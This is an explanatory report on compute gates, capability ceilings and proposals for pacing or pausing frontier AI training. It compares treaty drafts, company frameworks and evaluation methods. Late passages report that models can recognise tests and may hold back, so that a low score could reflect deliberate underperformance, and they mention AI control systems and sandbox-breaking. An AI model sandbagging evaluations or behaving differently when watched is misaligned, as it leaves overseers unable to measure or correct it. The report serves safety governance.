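# Approval Criteria and Safety Margins for Stepwise Increases in AI Training Compute

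## What is a compute gate, and what does passing one involve?

A compute gate is a checkpoint that an AI developer must pass before it may train a model with more computation than the current limit allows. The developer submits evidence about its present model and its readiness for a stronger one, and a person or body with the power to refuse decides whether training may begin. Gates are part of plans for resuming work on the most capable AI models after a halt or slowdown, in which governments or a group of companies would raise the limit in steps, perhaps tripling it each time, with a gate before every step. Companies and treaty drafters have proposed versions of this, but no international gate was in force in late 2026.

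Raising the compute limit in small steps is attractive because nobody can test a model before it exists. This way, developers can examine each new model before anyone builds the next one, and the approver can stop further increases while the strongest existing model is still fairly well understood.

### Training compute and effective compute

Developers build today's large models by running a lot of text, images or other data through a network and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, which performs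 about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 5,300 of these chips ten weeks of continuous work at that speed. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by showing it good answers or rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates that pretraining used 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. That share has since fallen. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, cites an estimate that post-training used about 20 percent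 of the training compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, finds that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

Algorithms also improve, so the same number of operations yields a better model each year. Effective compute accounts for this by measuring how much computation older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of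 about 3x a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 high-end chips in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth in effective pretraining compute, which includes growth in raw computation, at more than 10x a year.

Effective compute is harder to measure than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on individual innovations. The ones that help equally at every scale gave a combined gain of less than 10x, roughly a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 compute levels. Much of the rest seems to depend on training at large scale, and the measured rate of progress varies strongly with the older algorithm used as the baseline. Two careful teams could therefore assign different effective compute to the same training run.

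### Capability, danger thresholds and elicitation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. In others, experts spend days probing for one ability, such as writing code that breaks into a computer. Benchmarks quickly become less useful as models reach the top score, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits 179 models and 38 benchmarks to a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on this scale and GPT-5, in its high setting, scores 2.65. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture everything, and some models scored well above or below the prediction on coding tests. An approver should take these differences seriously, because a model with a modest overall score could still be strong in the one ability that could lead to a disaster.

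A danger threshold is the level of a particular capability at which a model without further safeguards could cause or enable catastrophic harm. One example is the point at which a model gives a novice enough help to make a biological weapon.

Test scores measure what a model did under the conditions of the test, which may be less than it can do. Elicitation means drawing out the rest through better prompts, access to tools, surrounding software or fine-tuning (a short round of further training). Heim and Koessler therefore recommend that thorough evaluations include fine-tuning. They also warn that small changes in wording can shift results considerably, and that it is difficult to prove a model lacks an ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have more often been able to tell a test from real use. High benchmark results also often overstate how useful a model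 is in practice, but missing an ability is the more serious error for an approver.

### Why the steps are in compute

More compute reliably lowers a model's prediction error, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law, and lower error tends to bring more capability. Many other quantities also track capability, but compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training, from the model's design and the amount of data. A model's capability score can be measured only after the model is trained, which is too late to help decide whether to train it.

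Compute is also hard to disguise, because a developer who cuts it while keeping the same methods ends up with a weaker model. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. And because compute costs money, a limit set high enough affects a few rich companies but not universities. On their optimistic assumptions about chip rental, the final pretraining run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26.

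Erben and colleagues estimate that developers can be sure a run will pass a given compute threshold only one to three weeks before pretraining starts. That is enough time to send a notice but far too little for an outsider to study the evidence. A gate would therefore have to require developers to apply before they commit their chips.

Training compute can also be counted in two ways, either from the hardware and its running time or from the model's size and its data. Across 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference hardly matters for a legal threshold that separates models by powers of ten, but it is nearly a third of a 3x step on a logarithmic scale, enough for a developer to gain substantial room under a limit by choosing the more favorable method. Erben and colleagues suggest reporting both figures and taking their geometric mean. A gate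 with narrow steps would need some such rule before the first application.

### Why compute cannot be the only test

Models with almost equal compute can differ greatly in ability. In an essay with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which had extra reasoning training and more time to think before answering. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. OpenAI has not published the figures, and it is only a best guess that o1 was built from GPT-4o, but the gap in scores is too large for these uncertainties to explain.

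The usual compute count also misses other sources of capability. In distillation, a small model learns by imitating a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities using 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. A regulator that counts only the small model's own training leaves out most of the computation behind its ability. Tools and surrounding software also make a finished model more capable, with no further training.

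Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be equivalent to increasing training compute by up to 5x to 20x, or between one and a half and almost three steps in a scheme with 3x steps. A developer under a strict compute limit could therefore gain as much as two full steps of capability without reaching a gate. Heim and Koessler expected these gains to reach a limit and doubted that they would let models skip whole generations of scaling. They wrote before reasoning models became common, and Epoch AI later found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months.

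The opposite error is also possible, because a model trained with enormous compute may be quite harmless. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations from compute to prediction error, then to capability, and then to risk. They conclude that compute should serve as a first filter and that capability tests should determine which protections a model needs.

### How a gate differs from a threshold in law

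Existing laws contain compute thresholds that are easily mistaken for gates. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, the best-known example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross this threshold. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

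Nobody approves anything at that point. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers to enforce these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluation of models before release, restrictions on access and fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover. These powers let the Commission intervene, but a provider still needs no permission to begin a training run of any size. At a compute gate, by contrast, the developer may not start until someone has approved the run.

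The United States had a similar trigger for a time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts, and California's governor vetoed a state bill that also used a compute threshold. The same article describes such a threshold as a filter and a trigger for closer scrutiny.

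The EU's threshold of 10^25 is outdated. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, with reviews twice a year, because the existing threshold would cover too many models. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The Commission can amend the figure by itself through a delegated act, but Article 51 still gave 10^25 in September 2026.

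### A ladder of 3x steps

In a hypothetical example, developers halt at some level of training compute, C, and the limit then triples at each gate. The last column of the table shows how long the same total growth would have taken at the earlier pace of 4x a year.

| Gate | Limit before | Limit after | Equivalent time at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | 3C | about 10 months |
| Second | 3C | 9C | about 19 months |
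| Third | 9C | 27C | about 29 months |

Two steps nearly cover the tenfold distance between the European line and the former American one.

The limit at each step of the ladder can count either raw operations or effective compute, which also accounts for algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithms improve 3x in the year before the first gate opens. If the limit counts raw operations, a developer at 3C has nine times the effective compute of the model at the halt, which amounts to two steps instead of one. If it counts effective compute, the developer's raw budget at 3C is the same as it was at C. (A halt would probably slow algorithmic progress too, since many of the gains seem to depend on large training runs.) The ladder here counts effective compute, with the methods in use at the halt as the baseline. Outsiders cannot easily verify effective compute, so a working scheme would probably cap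 raw operations as well.

Before each step the developer submits a file with five parts. For the first gate, from C to 3C, it would contain the following.

1. Measured capability. The developer reports how its best model at level C performed on tests of each dangerous ability, and how hard the testers tried to elicit more: which tools they supplied, whether they fine-tuned the model, how long they worked.
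2. Safety margin. The gate sets a capability ceiling, the highest measured capability it allows, some distance below the danger threshold. The developer shows that its results lie under the ceiling and that the distance is enough to absorb both what the tests missed and what the next step will add.
3. Safety evidence. This takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For a weak model the argument can be simply that it is unable to do the harm. A stronger model needs evidence about its behaviour and about the controls around it.
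4. Protections in place. These include security against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse and monitoring of what the model does inside the company. They have to work when training starts, because a thief need not wait for the release.
5. Signatures. A named executive vouches for the file, and the certifier, the person or body whose approval the gate requires, accepts or rejects it.

The certifier can inspect the protections directly, but the file's claims about the capabilities of a model at 3C are forecasts, because all the tests were on a model at C. If the certifier signs, the developer trains the larger model, tests it, and builds the next file on the results before applying for 9C. If the certifier refuses, the limit stays at C, and the developer can reapply with stronger protections or better evidence.

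## Who has proposed gates, and what would each require?

Several groups have proposed ways to hold back AI development and let it continue later, though none of their plans exactly matches the ladder of 3x steps. Some would limit the computation in a training run. Others would limit the model's capability, the algorithms developers may use, or the share of a company's chips that goes to research. Another idea is to change the kind of chips that factories produce.

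The basic idea of stopping and resuming based on evidence came earlier. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that all leading developers stop certain work whenever one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and resume after analysing those capabilities and putting adequate precautions in place. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), staff would report at regular intervals, whenever training compute passed a set level, and whenever they detected concerning capabilities. Work would halt beyond defined risk thresholds. Both schemes depend on somebody deciding what counts as "sufficiently dangerous" or "adequate", and the newer proposals have the same difficulty.

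### What each proposal would limit

The strictest limits on training compute come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its governance researchers want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Developers could still modify models that predate the treaty, using at most 10^23 operations of further training. Any permitted run above 10^22 operations would need approval.

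The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a little below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and people could keep using them.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can measure it before training. They set the compute limit below the level at which they expect danger with current algorithms, which leaves a buffer for better ones. By their figures, the buffer would not last long, because if algorithms improve 3x a year, a run of 10^24 operations would match a present-day run of 10^25 after about two years. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances general AI and allows only listed techniques in approved runs.

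Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster could do little training.

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation to governments. In it, the United States and China cooperate to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The research organisation Forethought explains in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that companies may keep researching new algorithms but must publish them, and a joint body called the Consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use.

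Plan A limits progress in more than one way. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the two countries pausing frontier research for a couple of years so that the industry can prepare for safe development. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe a compute cap-and-trade scheme that limits economic growth to one doubling a year, and a pause in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI", systems that can do nearly all white-collar work more cheaply and quickly than people. The mid-2030s pause is a capability ceiling in the sense used here, although it is far higher than a cautious first gate would allow.

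Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also prefers limits on capability to caps on compute. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for a law covering the leading AI companies, the last of which concerns the pace of development. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news outlet, authorities would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

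Other members of the AI Futures Project would limit how companies divide their compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that a company might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute for serving customers and at least 25 percent for published safety work. That would leave at most 5 percent for unpublished research and for training better models.

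The last proposal, a "hardwired pause", comes from a working paper that more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published in October 2026. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* explains that, for perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models. They would instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but are impractical for training. Three members of the group, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, write in Mint that some of these chips could have one approved model's design and parameters built into their circuits. Countries would phase out older training-capable chips as the new ones arrived.

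### Capability thresholds or compute caps

Amodei's fifth principle resembles a gate. Two companies with equal compute could receive different decisions because only one had done the safety work, whereas a cap on compute alone would treat them the same.

His critics at the AI Futures Project accept much of this. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their best guess at the ideal regime was a maximum level of risk, judged by independent assessors, such as 1 percent existential risk a month. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer algorithms, even ones a tenth as efficient, and could advance whenever they had strong evidence of safety. But assessing risk is subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with this regime than with a simple cap. The regime would also take longer to prepare.

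By December the group had moved further towards caps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers a limit on the compute that companies use for AI research and development, and links to a post in which the group argues against pacing by safety cases for now. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, but expects contested judgement calls whenever they use it, given the present state of risk assessment.

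A compute share is easier to check because it consists of hours of chip time. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure with four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the hours used and details such as who started it and which model or data it involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit and separates the jobs that make AI more capable from the rest. Work that improves both capability and safety counts as capability work.
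3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of a random sample of the projects that it classed as non-capability work.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In an illustration by Lifland and colleagues, a company uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities work without pacing and 20 percent with it, while the share for customers rises to 51 percent. This cuts capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3, slightly more than reversing one 3x step. The effect would fade as the company bought more chips. If it tripled its stock, it would be using almost as much compute on capabilities as before. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities regularly and adjust the required shares.

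The weakest point is classifying what counts as capability work. Dean and Larsen admit there is no precise definition of it, and that their basic procedure would not stop a company determined to cheat. Such a company could run experiments on outside chips without reporting them, or label capability research as something else. They argue further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure.

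The best argument for controlling research as well as large training runs comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. The estimate comes from his group's own forecasting model, and he thinks it slightly understates the delay. Even so, a compute gate that held back only the final run could delay a developer by weeks and give everyone else very little extra time.

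### What a developer would have to show

For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft already requires something like a gate file. Before training begins, the developer must give inspectors all the training code and data and an estimate of the operations the run will use. Inspectors check that the developer uses only approved techniques, and they can ask for copies of the model during and after training. If the copies show worrying abilities or behaviour, the treaty's technical body can pause the run. The same rules apply across the whole range, which spans a factor of 100, or a little more than four 3x steps.

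Beyond 10^24 operations a developer cannot simply submit a better file. Scher and colleagues suggest four possible conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has a record of solving its problems over several years;
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls exist against misuse and against the spread of dangerous AI;
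- a globally monitored project exists that develops AI with due caution.

Three of the four conditions proposed by Scher and colleagues describe the state of a research field or of the world's institutions, so no test on a particular model could satisfy them. The fourth concerns who would do the work. Governments could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues do not say how to measure expert agreement, or how fast compute should rise once the conditions hold. The technical body could authorise larger runs earlier for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but these exceptions do not raise the general limit.

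Plan A puts more weight on safety work done while AI is still advancing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a staged strategy that begins with control systems, in which separately trained AIs monitor one another while adversarial teams keep testing the defences. Interpretability work, which tries to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, comes next. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The pause at the top of Plan A is therefore a gate, because the passage of time alone would not end it. Kokotajlo himself does not expect researchers to solve these problems in time.

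Amodei's other principles would supply much of the evidence that his fifth requires. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control, and evaluators inside the companies would have roughly the access of an employee. (A fourth principle would impose a waiting period before a company could use a much stronger model to build its successors.)

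Amodei gives no values for the capability thresholds and does not define the central word, "corresponding", so an agency would have to decide how much more safety evidence a given gain in capability requires. Blocking a training run is harder still. The agency could rely on a forecast from the previous model, as at a compute gate, or test copies of the model during training and stop the run when one passed the threshold. Testing copies would measure capability more directly, but by then the developer would have a dangerous model.

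Under a compute share, a company would have to show only how it used its chips. The publication rule would give outsiders some insight into the company's safety research and discourage it from hiding capability work in the safety budget. The rule would not require the company to argue that its next model will be safe.

Lifland and colleagues propose an order for resuming training. Companies would first stop improving their models, for example by spending all their compute on customers. The government would then allow training again under either compute shares or a rule that companies may use only older models to automate AI research. The limit on assessed risk would come last. They chose this order because the later measures are harder to carry out, so a company would move to the next stage when regulators were ready, even if nothing about its own models had changed.

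### Early steps or a long pause

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause of a decade or more could hold without early steps, because countries would keep the economic benefits of running existing models, which lowers the cost of waiting. Chips built for a single model are unattractive today because new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause would remove that drawback, but a ladder with a new frontier model every year would bring it back. Early steps would therefore undermine the economics of the plan and require chips that can train models, which the plan phases out. Some research could continue in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where scientists would use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work.

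They answer the usual objection, that the United States or China would cheat, by arguing that training at this scale is hard to hide. Going far beyond current frontier models takes hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A country that cheated would have to disguise this as ordinary use, and would know that if caught it could lose the gains of future cooperation. They concede that hiding becomes easier as algorithms improve. The pause could also fail without a good census of existing chips, and the owners of approved models might become monopolists.

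Forethought's criticism of Plan A is that chips and published but forbidden algorithms would keep accumulating while governments hold capabilities down. A country or company that broke the agreement could apply all the forbidden algorithms almost at once and might have superintelligence within a week. More and more companies and countries would be able to try this during the 2030s. A gate limits the step from one permitted model to the next, but not how far a violator could jump.

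The MIRI draft lies between these two plans. Scher and colleagues would stop the relevant research but let existing chips remain, under inspection. They acknowledge that a state might then break out of the treaty quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry could take a decade or more. They accept this risk to keep the treaty politically possible. They think a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially but still be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be.

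Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. The timing of the next compute increase would then depend largely on China's pace, whatever the safety evidence showed.

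### Who would decide

In the MIRI draft, inspectors from the United States and China would both be present at the training site, and either could withhold written approval. The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. In practice, this procedure suits lowering a limit. The United States and China are the council's first members and each has a veto, so raising a limit permanently would need both countries' consent.

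Plan A gives decisions to the Consortium, so much depends on its voting rules. One critic, in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, doubts that democracies other than the United States would have much influence, because China would object to rules that let it be outvoted.

Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency, such as the US testing body CAISSI, and would require a defined administrative process before the government could block anything. OpenAI's plan, published within hours of his essay, would instead have the companies agree on common limits among themselves.

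The compute-share proposals rely on outside auditors with extensive access to the company, and the US government would set the percentages. Lifland and colleagues designed the proposals for American companies and hope to move to an international agreement as early as possible. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday leave the decision to pause to policymakers and do not say who would approve the models that go into the chips.

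The table compares the proposals with the five parts of the gate file.

| Proposal | Measured capability | Safety margin | Safety evidence | Protections in place | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Checks during approved runs | Compute limit below the expected danger level | Possible conditions for the whole field | Monitored chips and approved techniques | US and Chinese inspectors |
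| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Pause at top-expert-dominating AI | Gap between that level and superintelligence | Control systems, then interpretability | AIs that monitor one another; bans on dangerous algorithms | The Consortium |
| Fifth principle (Amodei) | Mandatory outside tests | Thresholds without values | "Corresponding" improvements, undefined | Security and monitoring assessed when training starts | A qualified agency |
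| Compute shares (Lifland and colleagues; Dean and Larsen) | Regular measurement, used to adjust the shares | Slower progress, with no fixed distance | Published safety work | Outside the scope of the limit | Auditors of chip use |
| Hardwired pause (Mint) | No new frontier models to test | Frontier frozen at approved models | No stated test for ending the pause | Chips impractical for training | Governments; approver of models unnamed |

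## How is a capability ceiling set and measured?

Amodei does not give values for his capability thresholds, and a certifier cannot enforce a threshold that has no value. Someone first has to choose an ability, find a test that tracks it, and decide which result is too high.

A capability ceiling can be domain-specific or general. A domain ceiling is a limit on what a model can do in one field, such as biology, cybersecurity or autonomous work (mainly automated AI research). A general ceiling is a limit on one overall measure of ability, regardless of use. AI companies already use domain thresholds in their safety policies. The most detailed proposal for a general ceiling dates from November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limiting how well a model predicts text.

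### From a threat to a test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's tests of that model, describes two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

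Nobody can test either level directly, because that would mean helping people build weapons. Testers instead use proxy tasks, which require similar skills but produce nothing dangerous. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic used expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. It also ran two uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's work, and some automated tests. Several of the automated tests concerned CB-1, and only one concerned CB-2.

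The right proxy depends on what an attacker lacks. A novice needs correct instructions, so testers can use knowledge questions or ask for a laboratory protocol. A skilled team trying to make something new needs judgement about which ideas would work, which is harder to score. The weaknesses that kept Mythos Preview below CB-2 were mostly in this kind of judgement. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment, lists a preference for complicated plans over practical ones and difficulty telling workable approaches from unworkable ones. In the scenario trial, expert graders found no participant's plan both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out.

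Anthropic has since reached the same conclusion about each of its strongest models. On 1 September it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

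Anthropic can still release a model that reaches CB-1, but it puts extra biological safeguards on the version for general use and gives vetted organisations a less restricted one. All of these models would have been blocked by a gate with its ceiling at CB-1 but allowed by one with its ceiling at CB-2.

### The missing pass mark

A proxy task becomes a ceiling only when someone decides which score is too high, preferably before seeing the results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes figures from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 that show how much depends on this decision. Participants worked with the model on demanding problems. In one scenario, involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would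 take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

A certifier that set the pass mark at a feasibility score of 5 would have passed Mythos 5.2 comfortably. One that refused any model whose work would take people more than ten working days to reproduce would have passed Opus 5.5 and failed Mythos 5.2. Both measures are reasonable. Feasibility is closer to the threat, but time saved gives earlier warning because it is already rising.

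The certifier would also have to fix the number of teams and say whether the best report or the average counts. The best of 50 reports will probably score higher than the best of 10, so a developer could make its model look safer by testing fewer teams.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic does not say what higher number would have changed its mind. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's approach has some merit, because a single number from a test with a few dozen participants would look more precise than it is, and experts can weigh evidence that a score leaves out. But a certifier needs to be able to refuse applicants who disagree with it, which is difficult without a rule that both sides knew beforehand. One compromise would be to require an outside review when a model exceeds a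 set score, and to refuse approval by default if the reviewers cannot agree.

The definition of the threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such an update can be justified as researchers learn more about what limits an attacker. But at a shared gate, the certifier should control the threshold's wording and judge each application by the version in force when the application arrived.

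### Cyber thresholds and their proxies

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. High requires safeguards before release, while Critical also requires them during development, so Critical is the more natural template for an approval required before training.

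OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution, and on 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. It began releasing Astra two days later with restrictions on its cyber abilities. As with CB-1, the threshold changed which protections the company needed but did not cap the model's ability. The seven months between the two decisions give an idea of how quickly models can advance from one threshold to the next.

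Testing for Critical is difficult because there is no list of unknown flaws to score a model against. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark instead tests whether a model can find 1,829 published flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. The benchmark is a good proxy for finding software flaws but a weaker one for attacking a defended system, which also requires turning a flaw into working access and avoiding detection.

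A pass mark on this benchmark would be difficult to set. At 80 percent, both models would fail. At 95 percent, both would pass, with little room left to distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. A Mozilla engineer who used Mythos 5.2 to search for flaws in Firefox reported that it roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. That comparison is with a different model, so the two results do not contradict each other, but scores cannot double on a benchmark where models already reach about 90 percent.

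### When the tests run out

Most capability tests can measure only a limited range, and a ceiling set beyond that range is useless. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

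A certifier could use METR's test for a ceiling of, say, eight hours, because a model that exceeded it would still get a measurable result. A ceiling of 40 hours could not be tested reliably until somebody had built and tried out enough longer tasks, because models at the edge of the test's range would pass or fail largely by chance. Longer tasks take time and skilled labour to build, and the cost rises with their length, so a body that planned several compute increases would need to start building the tests for the third before approving the first.

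In biology, capability assessments have come to rely mainly on human-run tests as automated ones became less informative. An outside review by MCNAIR found that Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on the model's failure in red-teaming to show strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas or give well-calibrated advice. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of was an RNA design task from May. Human experts can still find weaknesses in a model when automated tests have become too easy for it, but they are slow and few, and their judgements vary. They would also have to repeat the work at every gate.

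Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A low score may then reflect either inability or a choice to hold back, and a capability ceiling is meaningful only if the certifier can rule out the second.

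### Perplexity as a general ceiling

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the same difficulty with a measure that does not depend on particular tasks. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) points out that GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-3 period, and that it would make little sense to try the earlier models on most of today's. Throughout this time, developers have measured how well a model predicts text it did not see in training.

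Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, the standard definition is:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the cross-entropy loss. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero. Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, which average 0.92, so the perplexity is about 2.5. The model was roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among two and a half equally likely options.

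Pachocki published log-perplexity scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and linked some of them to abilities that appeared at around those scores. The table's middle columns follow from the formula, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
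| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Unknown |

The differences look small, but OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year before the upgrade to about 0.76 brought the breakthroughs. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects current alignment checks to become less reliable in that range.

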